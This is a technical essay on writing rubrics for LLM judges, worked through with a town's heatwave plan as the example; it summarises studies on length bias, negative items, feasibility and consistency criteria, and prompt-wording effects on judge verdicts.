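The formula doesn't make scores from different judges comparable. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded OpenAI's research system on the *ResearcherBench* questions, its average coverage was 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Across the three systems they graded, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the items that asked for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that asked for a list or for depth. A council that wanted a pass mark of 0.70 would have to set it for a specific judge.

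Suppose the plan also advises residents to stop taking prescribed medicines on hot days, and the list includes an item for this with a weight of −4. As in Autorubric, a fault reduces the numerator but not the denominator, so the score falls to (15 − 4) / 20 = 0.55.

The writer then adds a sentence: "The town will also check on old people living alone and arrange transport to the cooled rooms." The writer doesn't specify who will check, how often, or where the vehicles will come from. But if the judge accepts these bare mentions, the plan gains 5 points of weight and scores (20 − 4) / 20 = 0.80. This more than offsets the 4 points lost to the dangerous advice, so the plan now scores higher than it did before that advice was added.

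### Why longer texts score higher

If a list has only positive items and the judge applies it correctly, extra text can satisfy more items but can't lower the score. Scores should therefore rise with length even if the judge has no bias toward long texts. They would also rise if such a bias led the judge to mark items as met too readily.

In ResearchRubrics, the benchmark of long research reports, Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score for the Gemini and OpenAI systems, so length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in those scores. The correlation was weaker for Perplexity's system, which wrote the shortest reports. Sharma and colleagues think most of the correlation reflects the extra information in longer reports, but they accept that a bias towards length could affect even narrow yes/no items. The correlation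 fits both explanations, and they did not separate them by varying a report's length while keeping its information the same. Each system also wrote only one report per request, so the correlation comes partly from comparing reports on different subjects.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question, graded by the same judge, and found that longer answers ranked higher. On one set of questions, a doubling in length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. But the longer answers may simply have contained more information.

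Changing the length on purpose doesn't solve this if the content changes too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models gave concise, default or detailed answers on request. The median answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and scores rose with length for both models. The paper acknowledges that a model asked for detail adds facts as well as words. It also reports length-adjusted scores, but such an adjustment could penalise a text for being complete.

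The best evidence that judges reward content rather than length comes from exam questions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's (about 520 characters against 230), and their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they were more complete. That is plausible, but the averages would also be nearly equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly less complete and the judges gave them extra credit for length.

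The council can run the missing experiment on about ten plans. For each plan, it makes one copy that restates the existing measures until the text is twice as long, and another that adds a single sentence naming every missing point. The judge is giving credit for length if the first copy scores higher than the original, and for mere mentions if the second does.

### Defences against padding and bare mentions

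The simplest defence is a length limit. In *MA-Bench*, models are told that the limit is 3,000 words, and a program cuts everything after that before grading. The limit reduced the rank correlation between a model's average length and its score from 0.70 to 0.26. Part of that drop is automatic, since words beyond the limit can't add to the score. The limit also lowered the average model's score by 0.098, so it tests selection as well as knowledge. That is reasonable for a plan that staff must use in an emergency.

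A length limit doesn't prevent bare mentions, because they take up very little space, so the rubric writer has to specify in each item what counts as coverage. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give every required item a condition for passing and a condition for failing, and the failing condition often describes a vague answer. In a fictional crisis over Cuba, one item requires the brief to name the partner governments, the countries willing to receive refugees and the UN refugee agency. A brief that refers only to "allies" fails. Claude Opus 5 wrote a brief that cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", and the judge failed it on that item.

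The council can do the same by splitting its important points into details:

| Original point | New items, each with weight 1 |
|---|---|
| Checks on old people living alone (weight 3) | The plan says who will make the checks; how often they will make them; what they will do if nobody answers |
| Transport to the cooled rooms (weight 2) | The plan says who will provide the transport; how residents can ask for it |

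The total weight is still 20, but the seventeen-word sentence now satisfies none of these five items, and the plan stays at 0.55. A plan that covers the topic partially gets partial credit without a "partly met" verdict. The feasibility score still covers whether eight staff could make the promised checks.

Another option is to grade each item on several levels. For one benchmark in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a judge scores the coverage of each item as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a bare mention earned 0.25, the heatwave plan would score (11 + 1.25) / 20, or about 0.61. However, judges have to choose among more labels, which lowered exact agreement in the experiments on score levels. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures breadth (the range of directions a report covers) separately from depth (how far it follows a chain of related knowledge). A report that touches on everything lightly then scores high only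 on breadth.

The prompt can also tell the judge to distinguish mentioning a point from covering it well. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) instruct a judge that scores quality from 0 to 100 to distinguish superficial mention from partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment. They also tell it that length alone deserves no credit, that a longer list isn't better coverage if its entries are repetitive or generic, and that a short answer can earn a high score. These instructions are sensible and easy to add, but Liu and Wang did not test the judge with and without them, so nobody knows how much they help.

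In their system, the instructions also apply only to graded qualities. Explicit requirements are either met or not met, and the two kinds of score combine as follows:

total = number of requirements met + (sum of quality scores) / (101 × number of qualities)

The second part is always below 1, so quality only breaks ties between texts that meet the same number of requirements. A heatwave plan that mentions all ten points would beat one that treats nine thoroughly. The formula suits requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, but when it is used for coverage, how the judge scores bare mentions matters even more.

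### Negative items

Negative items penalize careless additions, which positive items can't do. About 12% of the *MA-Bench* items are negative. One applies when a brief treats a moderate-confidence intelligence assessment as confirmed fact. The models committed about a quarter of the faults these items describe, or roughly four per brief. GPT-6 Astra committed the fewest but ranked fifth in overall score, so avoiding mistakes and covering the required points are partly separate abilities.

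Judges seem to be worse at applying negative items than positive ones. Four trained planners graded a sample of verdicts, and the judge agreed with their majority with a kappa of 0.49 to 0.83 on positive items, 0.37 on ordinary faults and 0.21 on the most serious faults. The percentages imply that, in the 22 verdicts on serious faults with a clear majority, the planners found the fault in 2 and the judge found it in 10, including those 2. The planners also agreed less with one another on faults than on positive items.

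The format of the verdicts probably contributed. In *MA-Bench*, "pass" on a negative item means the fault is present, and the judge lists only the items that fail. If the judge omits a negative item by mistake, the brief receives the penalty. Thirteen negative items were also worded the opposite way during the planners' test, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected them. The council should avoid "pass" and "fail" and ask a plain question: "Does the plan advise anyone to stop taking prescribed medicines?" The judge should support a "yes" with a quotation from the plan, so that a person can check it before the plan loses 4 points.

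The rubric also needs a rule for scores below zero. A plan that meets one point with weight 3 and includes the dangerous advice scores (3 − 4) / 20 = −0.05. Autorubric would raise this to 0, the same score as a blank page. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues keep negative scores to preserve the difference. Either way, the council should also report the faults separately. A score of 0.55 could belong to a plan that covers 15 of the 20 points of weight and includes the dangerous advice, or to a harmless one that covers only 11, and the two need very different corrections.

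### What the list leaves out

The dangerous advice lowered the plan's score by 0.20 only because the list's author had thought to include an item for it. Without that item, a judge that follows the list gives the plan 0.75 and never mentions medicines. Similarly, a plan that prepares for a power cut during the heatwave gets no credit for that, because the council's ten points don't include power cuts. A judge told to add its own criteria would grade each plan against a different list. Liu and Wang's prompt explicitly forbids adding criteria.

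This limits what *ResearcherBench* can measure. Xu and colleagues want to know whether AI systems can offer new insights on unsolved questions, but their formula credits only insights the experts had already listed, even if a system offers a better one.

Working without a list would be worse, however, because omissions are hard to see in a fluent brief where nearly every sentence is fine. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used keywords to sort the judge's explanations for 31,882 failed positive items. About 60% were plain omissions, under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28% were unclassified.

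### Can a model write the list?

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested whether a model could find the criteria that experts would choose. Their tasks came from due diligence, the checks lawyers and advisers make before a company signs a deal. They developed the method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and an expert list of 58 to 73 criteria that the model never saw.

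GPT-5.6 Sol proposed criteria by working freely from the task and documents, by going through the contracts clause by clause, by following each company or person across documents, and by starting from individual facts. It also revised earlier proposals to make them more specific. This produced between 336 and 478 candidates per task. For each expert criterion, another call to the same model judged whether any candidate stated the same requirement. By this test, the candidates included 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

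Four hundred criteria are too many to grade with, so Karkehabadi and colleagues then ranked the candidates without using the experts' list. For comparison, they also made a selection using the list, repeatedly adding the candidate that covered the most expert criteria still missing. The table shows the share of the experts' criteria that each selection covered.

| Criteria kept | Ranked without the experts' list | Picked with the experts' list in view |
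|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, the gap is 52.7 percentage points. Most of the experts' criteria were among the candidates, but the ranking put them too far down. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now selecting criteria rather than generating them.

The result is weaker evidence about the judgement of language models than it looks, because a formula, not a language model, ranked the candidates. It scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours among the other candidates. That favours requirements the model had proposed many times in slightly different words and puts rare but important ones at the bottom. Two methods that did use a language model to thin out the candidates also did badly. They lowered F1, which here combines the share of expert criteria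 found with the share of candidates that match one, by 0.098. But the same model did much better when it wrote a list in one call, finding 78.2% of the experts' criteria on average, compared with 87.2% for the full set of candidates. Neither list had a 60-criterion limit in that comparison.

Adding new ways of searching for criteria helped more than extending the existing searches. Adding a search by clause, by company or person, or by fact raised the share of expert criteria found by 6 to 10 percentage points, while extending the existing searches added at most 1.5. The council could go through its briefing fact by fact, then consider each group of people at risk, and then imagine a hot day hour by hour, which is likely to make someone think of a power cut.

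The exact figures could easily change, because there were only four test tasks and no human checked the matches. An expert list is also not the only correct list, so a candidate criterion that matches nothing on it may still be good.

Smaller models are much worse at matching experts' criteria. Dhole and Agichtein found that criteria written by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters bore little resemblance to the physicians', although showing the model human lists for similar questions helped. Liu and Wang's model, with 4 billion parameters, matched 31% of the experts' criteria for chat requests and 47% for requests with detailed instructions. After it was trained further to write lists that pick the preferred answer, it matched only 27% and 39%, but its lists picked the preferred answer about as often as before. One list can therefore rank texts about as well as another while missing more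 of the experts' criteria.

Two people, or a person and a model, can check for missed criteria with little effort by writing lists independently. Dhole and Agichtein's measure of missed criteria is the share of items on one list that have no close match on the other. If that share is high, the lists need another round. When cutting a long list down, the council should consider what each candidate adds to the items already chosen, instead of rating every candidate separately and keeping the top ten.

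### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A list can also wrongly penalize a text that solves the problem in an unexpected way. Suppose a plan has staff lend portable air conditioners to residents who can't leave home. The plan loses 2 of the 20 points because it doesn't provide transport to the cooled rooms, even though the people who needed the transport can now stay cool at home.

One remedy is to name the purpose instead of the method, as in "Residents who cannot walk to a cooled room have another way to cool down." Liu and Wang have their model run a similar test on each criterion by asking whether several substantively different good answers could satisfy it. The judge then has more to interpret and might pass a vague promise of "support at home." The narrow item is the right one if the council specifically wants transport, perhaps because the town already owns a minibus.

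Many systems derive coverage criteria by comparing good and bad sample answers. Liu and Wang object that this can miss requirements that all the samples meet or all of them fail. If none of the plans borrowed from other towns mentions a power cut, comparing them won't produce an item about one. Sample plans are useful for finding unclear items, but the first draft of the criteria should come from the task.

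The council can also ask the judge for two unscored notes on each plan: measures that fit no item on the list, and advice that might cause harm. A person reads the notes and decides whether the list needs a new item. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues fixed each list before grading so that every model was graded on the same version, and the council should do the same after its pilot. If a later plan reveals a serious gap, the judge has to apply the new item to every plan, including those already graded. This takes one short call per plan, because the earlier verdicts don't need to be redone.

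## Writing feasibility and consistency criteria

A judge can usually settle a coverage item by finding one sentence, such as one that states who will check on old people living alone. To assess feasibility and consistency, the judge has to check sentences against other information. The town's draft promises daily visits to old people living alone, and nothing in that sentence shows that the staff can't make them. The judge also needs the briefing to find the problem with the draft's reference to five cooled buildings.

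The judge needs facts from outside the plan to grade feasibility, while grading consistency requires it to compare passages that may be many pages apart.

### How closely judges match experts on feasibility

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare AI-written research proposals. The researchers saw two anonymous proposals at a time, in a field they knew, and picked a winner, called a tie or rejected both, on overall quality and on four criteria. This produced over 6,000 comparisons. Chen and colleagues then gave the pairs to 14 LLM judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, and measured how often each judge chose the experts' winner, with half credit for ties.

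| Criterion | Agreement between experts | Average judge against experts | Best judge against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 56.8% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 63.0% | 68.5% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 58.4% | 64.6% |

Feasibility came last. Only three judges scored above 60%, and the weakest scored 54.9%, when guessing would give 51.7%.

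The experts also agreed with one another least on feasibility, but their agreement was only 0.6 percentage points lower than on novelty, while the judges' average was 4.6 points lower. Disagreement among the experts therefore probably explains only part of the judges' difficulty.

The two measures probably treat ties differently, so the table doesn't show that the judges were better than the experts. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha on feasibility was 0.59, much higher than it would be if they agreed barely more often than chance. They probably disagreed mostly about whether a pair was a tie, and rarely chose opposite winners.

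The experts had little information for judging feasibility, because the background material for each pair contained only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers. It didn't specify a budget, team or deadline, so each expert presumably had to assume these. The feasibility ratings the AI systems received also had correlations above 0.95 with their ratings on the other criteria. Perhaps the better systems were better on every criterion, or perhaps a good general impression made a proposal look more feasible.

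### Judges that agree with each other

Ma, Liu and colleagues report much higher agreement in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), but mostly between judges. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research proposals from four AI systems on 100 topics. The judges gave the same feasibility verdict in 83.4% and 83.7% of comparisons in the two versions of the experiment. They agreed on significance and clarity in only 68.9% to 72.5%.

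Two researchers ranked the proposals on ten of the topics, which gave 30 feasibility comparisons between Ma and colleagues' system and its rivals. The researchers chose opposite winners in five of the 30 comparisons (17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the opposite winner to a researcher in 15% of cases. In this small sample, the model disagreed with the researchers about as often as they disagreed with each other.

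Across all five criteria, the two judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time. A judge and a researcher agreed about 64% of the time, and the two researchers agreed only 44% of the time, largely because one of them called many ties.

These figures are more encouraging than those from Ideation Arena, but the two sets are hard to compare because the four systems wrote very different proposals, with average lengths from 931 to 3,274 words. Large differences are easier to agree on.

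Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well judges agreed with one another and with human labels on the same texts. The judges were three LLMs and Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In all seven of their sets with graded scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On whole conversations with chatbots, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.61 between judges and 0.35 between judges and labels. If a council asks two models to score a plan's feasibility and both give the same score, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the score is right.

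### Easy and possible are different things

The explanations that Ma and colleagues collected suggest what the judges meant by feasibility. Their system, which produced ambitious proposals, lost 309 of 400 feasibility comparisons with a rival that produced simpler ones. All 309 explanations for these losses named an obstacle in the ambitious proposal. About three quarters mentioned its scale, access to data or the number of parts to integrate, and about half mentioned the need for people to label data.

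Yet when Ma and colleagues searched 270 of the explanations, they found only one that called the losing proposal infeasible, impossible or impractical. The judges seem to have mostly judged which proposal was less work, although their instructions warned that lower cost or a shorter duration alone should not decide between two credible plans. Explanations can be rationalisations, so this is only a clue to how the judges reached their verdicts.

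The feasibility criterion should test whether a plan fits the town's limits and give no extra credit for staying far below them. A judge that compares effort will score a plan that only prints leaflets above one that organises 150 visits a day, even if the staff can easily make those visits.

Ma and colleagues worded the feasibility criterion in two ways. The judges had to decide which idea offered an academic group a more credible path to building and testing it. A separate critic model, which criticised drafts while the system was writing them, had to decide whether a few people could do the work before a conference deadline with a university laboratory's computers. The critic's version is easier to apply because it specifies the people, time and equipment, but nobody tested whether it gives better verdicts.

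Even the critic's version leaves out numbers that a judge may need. One finished proposal, about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, calls for three people to label each of 400 real cases. If each reading takes ten minutes, the 1,200 readings take 200 hours. A judge can calculate this, but it can't decide whether 200 hours is too much unless it is given the number of hours the laboratory can spare.

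### A feasibility scale without limits

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on texts closer to the heatwave plans. Italian psychology students wrote 67 essays of about 2,500 to 3,000 words, each proposing a project to improve well-being. Five models scored every essay three times on four criteria, including feasibility (0 to 6) and coherence (0 to 10).

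Gaggioli and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similarly the models ranked the essays. W is 1 when all graders produce the same ranking, and it was 0.29 for coherence and 0.08 for feasibility. Five graders who ranked the essays at random would average about 0.2, so the models agreed only slightly on coherence.

The feasibility figure is below the chance level, probably because of ties. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 gave average feasibility scores of 5.97 out of 6, and two other models averaged exactly 5.00. These models gave nearly every essay the same score, so there was hardly any ranking to compare.

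The models' feasibility and coherence scores did not track the teachers' scores. The rank correlations between each model and the teachers ran from −0.07 to 0.17 for feasibility and from −0.12 to 0.01 for coherence. The models are old, though, and the teachers' feasibility scores ran only from 3 to 6, with an average of 5.33, which left few differences for a judge to find. Nobody recorded which teacher graded which essay, so the teachers' reliability is unknown.

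The wording of the scale may have contributed. In summary, its bands were:

| Score | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | Fully feasible, with clear steps for carrying it out |
| 4 | Feasible, but short of detail about how to carry it out |
| 2–3 | Questionable feasibility |
| 0–1 | Unrealistic or impractical |

The score bands don't include a budget, staff or deadline. The difference between a 4 and a 6 is the amount of detail, which a judge can assess without checking whether the project would work. An hourly timetable for the 1,200 visits could raise the town's draft to a 6, even though the visits are impossible.

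### How well can experts judge feasibility?

Agreement with experts is a good target only if the experts are right. None of these experiments can show whether they are, because nobody carried out the proposals. Chen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both collected opinions before any work had begun.

An older project came slightly closer to a real test. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to propose medical hypotheses by following chains of related papers. Clinicians and biomedical researchers rated its hypotheses above 3.5 out of 5 for feasibility and impact, and some of the hypotheses anticipated recent studies. But a few successes picked out afterwards don't show how often a high rating was correct. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to follow up the low-rated hypotheses as well.

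The council is in a better position than the researchers, because other towns have already tried many of the same measures. If a town planned 150 visits a day last summer and recorded how many its staff made, its plan is a test case with a known answer. The council could use ten or twenty such plans to test whether the judge, or its own experts, can tell which measures fail.

Separating calculations from forecasts also helps. The judge should do the calculations, such as working out whether eight people can make 1,200 visits in a day. Two experienced officials may well disagree about a forecast, such as whether 40 volunteers will turn up in August. The judge can list the forecasts on which the plan depends, but a person should decide how likely they are.

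### A feasibility criterion for the heatwave plan

The council first has to put its limits in the prompt. The factual briefing already contains most of them, but a few assumptions are missing:

| Limit | Already in the briefing | What the council should add |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €60,000 for the summer; €900 a day to open a cooled building | The number of hot days to plan for, such as 20 |
| Staff | Eight people working eight hours a day; 20 minutes for a visit | Whether plans may count on overtime or volunteers |
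| Time | Nothing | The date by which everything must be ready, such as 1 June |

The number of hot days can decide whether a plan is affordable. Opening all three buildings costs €2,700 a day. Over 20 hot days that comes to €54,000, which leaves €6,000 of the €60,000 budget for everything else. Over 25 hot days it comes to €67,500, so the buildings alone exceed the budget. If the prompt doesn't give the number of hot days, the judge may use a different number on each run.

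The deadline rules out measures that are affordable but would be finished too late. Installing air conditioning in a fourth building might fit the budget and still be useless if the work takes until September.

The judge also has to consider the measures together. Suppose a plan includes 120 visits a day, which take 40 staff hours, one staff member in each of three cooled rooms for eight hours, which takes 24, and ten hours of handing out water. Each measure on its own fits within the 64 staff hours available a day, but together they need 74.

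The judge should begin by listing each measure with the money, daily staff hours and preparation time it needs. An ordinary program can then add up each column and compare the totals with the limits. The judge does only the part that requires reading, and a person can check its list in a few minutes.

The criterion itself could read:

> Use only the limits stated above. Find every measure that the town could not carry out as written. For each one, quote the sentence, name the limit it breaks and show the calculation. Do not lower the score for a measure that fits the limits but is ambitious or hard work. If a number you need is missing, answer "cannot tell" and name the number.

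For the town's draft, a good answer would quote the promise of daily visits, name the staff limit and show that 1,200 visits of 20 minutes take 400 hours, when only 64 are available. A reply that calls the visits "challenging to implement" would not follow the instruction. Asking for the step that breaks a limit also makes errors easier to find. If the judge wrongly uses an hour per visit, the mistake will be visible in the calculation.

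The six feasibility bands from the rewritten rubric still apply, but they need a rule for plans whose measures each fit within the limits but exceed one when combined. If the total is more than 10% over a limit, the judge can count the measures the town would have to drop, starting with the supporting ones. In the 74-hour example, dropping the water distribution brings the total down to 64 hours. The plan scores 3 because the town loses one supporting measure.

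The council should decide in advance how to handle wrong feasibility verdicts, particularly if it uses feasibility as a gate or a cap. Writers can point out that the judge misread their plan if they get the quoted sentence and the calculation, but not if they get only a score of 1.

### Contradictions that judges let pass

The evidence on consistency is thinner, and one result is easy to misread. Rao and Callison-Burch's texts included 72 short replies from conversations, 23 of which human raters had marked as not understandable. The three LLM judges and Jev were each right about only four to eight of those 23, or at most 34.8%.

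Some of the 23 replies contradicted themselves. In one, a speaker says he doesn't watch a programme "but" doesn't really watch it. Two of the three raters marked the reply as not understandable, but all the judges accepted it. GPT-5.6 Luna's stated reason was that the meaning was clear despite the repetition.

However, the criterion didn't mention contradictions. It was whether a reader could tell what the person was trying to say, even if the reply wasn't well formed. By that standard, the judges' verdict is defensible, and the raters applied a stricter rule than the written one. The result suggests that a judge may ignore a contradiction if the criterion is about something else, such as clarity, but it doesn't show that judges can't find contradictions.

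Another finding by Rao and Callison-Burch is more worrying, because there the scale did mention consistency. Of Jev's 12 most confident errors on a set of chatbot answers, five concerned coherence. In all five, Jev and the LLM judges chose the top level, "fully clear and internally consistent throughout", when the human label was one level lower. These are only a few cases, and the top level requires both clarity and consistency, so the human annotators may have objected to either. But fluent text is usually clear, and a judge that reads the two requirements together could easily give the top score for clarity alone.

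The coherence scale for the student essays has a similar weakness. Its top band requires a highly coherent and logically structured essay, and its lower bands describe logical gaps and text that is hard to follow. A heatwave plan can be well organised and pleasant to read while giving its trigger temperature as 32°C on page 2 and 35°C in the annex.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges came closest to human raters when the levels described something visible in the text. They compared criteria for grading essays by learners of English. The levels for cohesion name particular devices, such as transitional words, while the levels for grammar mostly differ in whether there are "many", "some" or "minimal" errors. The judges exactly matched the human score for cohesion in 36% to 45% of essays, close to the 45% of essays on which two human raters matched each other. For grammar, the judges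 matched the human score in only 0.4% to 19% of essays, while the human raters matched each other in 50%.

The judges also agreed with human labels more on the amount of detail in chatbot answers, which is easy to see, than on correctness, coherence or complexity. Weighted kappa was 0.58 to 0.69 for detail and at most 0.33 for the other three.

Rao and Callison-Burch noticed the pattern afterwards and did not rewrite any criteria to test it. The criteria also differ in other ways, and a second classifier they tested, Perplexity's Decider, did best on syntax instead of cohesion. Still, the advice that follows from the pattern is easy to follow. A judge can look for "two passages give different trigger temperatures", whereas "some inconsistencies" requires it to decide how many inconsistencies are enough.

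### A consistency criterion for the heatwave plan

The best way to make a contradiction visible is to require both halves of it:

> Find pairs of passages that cannot both be true. The first must come from the plan, and the second may come from the plan or the briefing. Copy both passages word for word and explain in one sentence why they conflict. If there are none, return an empty list.

For the town's draft, the judge should copy the sentence about five cooled buildings and the line in the briefing that lists three. A program can discard any pair with a quotation that doesn't occur in the documents, but it can't determine whether the passages conflict. A person should therefore read every pair that the judge labels serious, since these are few and a single one lowers the consistency score to 2.

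The judge is explicitly allowed to return an empty list because a judge that has to look for faults may find too many, as happened in the military planning benchmark. The critic in Ma and colleagues' system can likewise report no problems, or up to six, and must quote the passage for each one. A contradiction requires quoting both passages, because either may look correct without the other.

Several things look like contradictions but aren't, and the prompt should exclude them:

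- **Exceptions.** Cooled rooms can close at 6 p.m. on most days and at 9 p.m. on Fridays.
- **Different groups or dates.** Staff can visit some residents daily and phone others twice a week.
- **Missing information.** If the plan never names the official in charge, it loses a coverage point.
- **Repetition.** If the plan mentions five cooled buildings in six places, that is one wrong fact and counts once.

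Another borderline case is a step that depends on something no other step provides. Suppose staff are to phone everyone on a register of old people living alone, but the town has no register and the plan doesn't include making one. Ma and colleagues' critic classifies missing inputs like this as a consistency problem. In the heatwave rubric they fit better under feasibility, because there is no second passage to quote and the town can't make the calls.

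Distant passages are harder to compare in a long plan. The judge can first list every number, date, place and responsible person, with the passage where each one occurs, and then compare the entries that refer to the same thing. For example, 32°C on page 2 would appear next to 35°C in the annex. If the judge misses a conflict, the list also shows whether it missed one of the passages or read both and failed to notice that they disagree.

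The council can test all this by planting errors itself. Vasu and colleagues did something similar when they replaced one or more papers in a valid chain with irrelevant ones. The model had to decide whether the chain was still valid and identify each place where it broke. In the harder version, the chain broke once and then continued sensibly on another subject. Training on such chains raised the small model's average F1 for telling valid chains from broken ones by 22 percentage points.

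The answer key was uncertain because a larger model had labelled which papers were relevant, and its labels matched those of human experts on only about 63% of a sample. The council can avoid that problem by planting a contradiction in a heatwave plan. If it changes one number in a plan that two people have checked, it knows exactly what the judge should find.

The council should make two copies of each plan, one with the conflicting numbers in the same paragraph and one with them ten pages apart. If the judge finds the close pairs but misses the distant ones, the council should give it the list of facts or split the comparison into smaller calls. The council should also test the unchanged plan to measure how often the judge reports contradictions that aren't there.

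### When the judge can't tell

Both criteria need a "cannot tell" answer, but adding one may not be enough. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested could answer "cannot assess" on yes/no criteria, but on two sets with 1,225 verdicts per judge, none of the LLM judges ever did. They may have had no reason to, but the instructions also told them to use the option rarely.

In another set, 18 replies came from conversations that were missing the fact the reply was supposed to use. The human raters marked the criterion as met for all 18, but each LLM judge marked it as unmet for 12 or 13. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, wrote that it had received no fact and that the reply therefore didn't use one. A judge could fail a plan in the same way if the council forgets to attach the briefing, so the prompt should describe exactly when to answer "cannot tell".

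That answer has two common causes. If the briefing lacks a fact, such as the number of hot days, the council should add it and grade all the plans again. If the plan lacks a number, the council should ask the writer for it. For example, a grader can't tell whether "Staff will check regularly on old people living alone" breaks a limit, because "regularly" doesn't specify how often.

Until the answer arrives, a program can calculate the score twice, once assuming the unclear measure works and once assuming it fails. Suppose a plan scores 9 for coverage and 5 for consistency, and its only problem is the vague promise of checks. If there are enough staff to do the checks, feasibility is 5 and the total is 3.6 + 4 + 2 = 9.6. If there aren't, one central measure fails, feasibility is 1, and the cap reduces the total from 6.4 to 4. The council should report the range from 4 to 9.6 and say which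 number is missing. If the writer never supplies it, the lower score should stand, because otherwise writers will soon learn to leave the numbers out.

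## Wording, order and examples in the rubric text

If the council rewords its heatwave rubric without changing the meaning, such as by replacing "names an official in charge" with "says which official is responsible", the judge's verdicts should stay the same. If it cuts the staff in the briefing from eight to four, some plans should lose points for feasibility. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that ignores the rubric will pass the first, and one whose verdicts change after any edit, however trivial, will pass the second.

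### Changes that keep the meaning

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with a description for each score. The normal prompt listed the descriptions from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, on 2,780 answers that people had also scored.

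| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores that changed | GPT-4o: rank correlation with humans | Qwen3-8B: scores that changed | Qwen3-8B: rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

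Most of the changed scores moved by one point, and correlations with human scores changed very little. Qwen3-8B changed nearly half its scores when the rubric listed the scores from 5 to 1, yet its correlation rose slightly. Such changes matter to a writer whose plan falls from a 4 to a 3, but they don't show that either order is worse.

Some of the changes in the table are noise, but Li and colleagues did not grade the answers twice with the same prompt, so the amount is unknown. Kim and colleagues reran identical prompts on the same benchmark when they studied reversed scales, and about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's scores and 19% of GPT-5-mini's changed. Noise could therefore explain a small part of the changes or most of them, depending on the judge.

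Li and colleagues recommend using a strong model, listing the descriptions from best to worst or labelling them with letters, and avoiding a random order. The advice about order and labels has weak support. On the two datasets with human scores, listing from 5 to 1 raised the correlation with those scores in eight of ten combinations of judge and dataset, but never by more than 0.032. Letters raised it in five and lowered it in five. Random order improved GPT-4o's correlation on both datasets, although they say it tends to hurt every judge. The council can list its bands from best to worst, but it should expect little improvement.

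Reference answers had a larger effect. Adding an answer labelled as worth a 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores. With such an answer and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.605 on one set, up from 0.567 for a single run without the answer, and 0.634 on the other, up from 0.553. A top answer shows the judge what a 5 looks like, so it should change some scores. Answers labelled 1 to 4 were riskier, because three of the judges then tended to give scores close to the label. If the council includes only one sample plan, it should be an excellent one. Sets of graded sample essays had mixed effects in the experiments described earlier.

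Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the effect of rewording from run-to-run noise. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a safety policy and answered "safe" or "unsafe". A model rewrote the policy, and three people checked that every rewrite kept the same obligations, exceptions and burden of proof. Each judge also graded every record three times with the original policy. The table's three right-hand columns show, in percentage points, how much more often verdicts changed after a rewrite than between identical runs.

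| Judge | Verdicts that changed between identical runs | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

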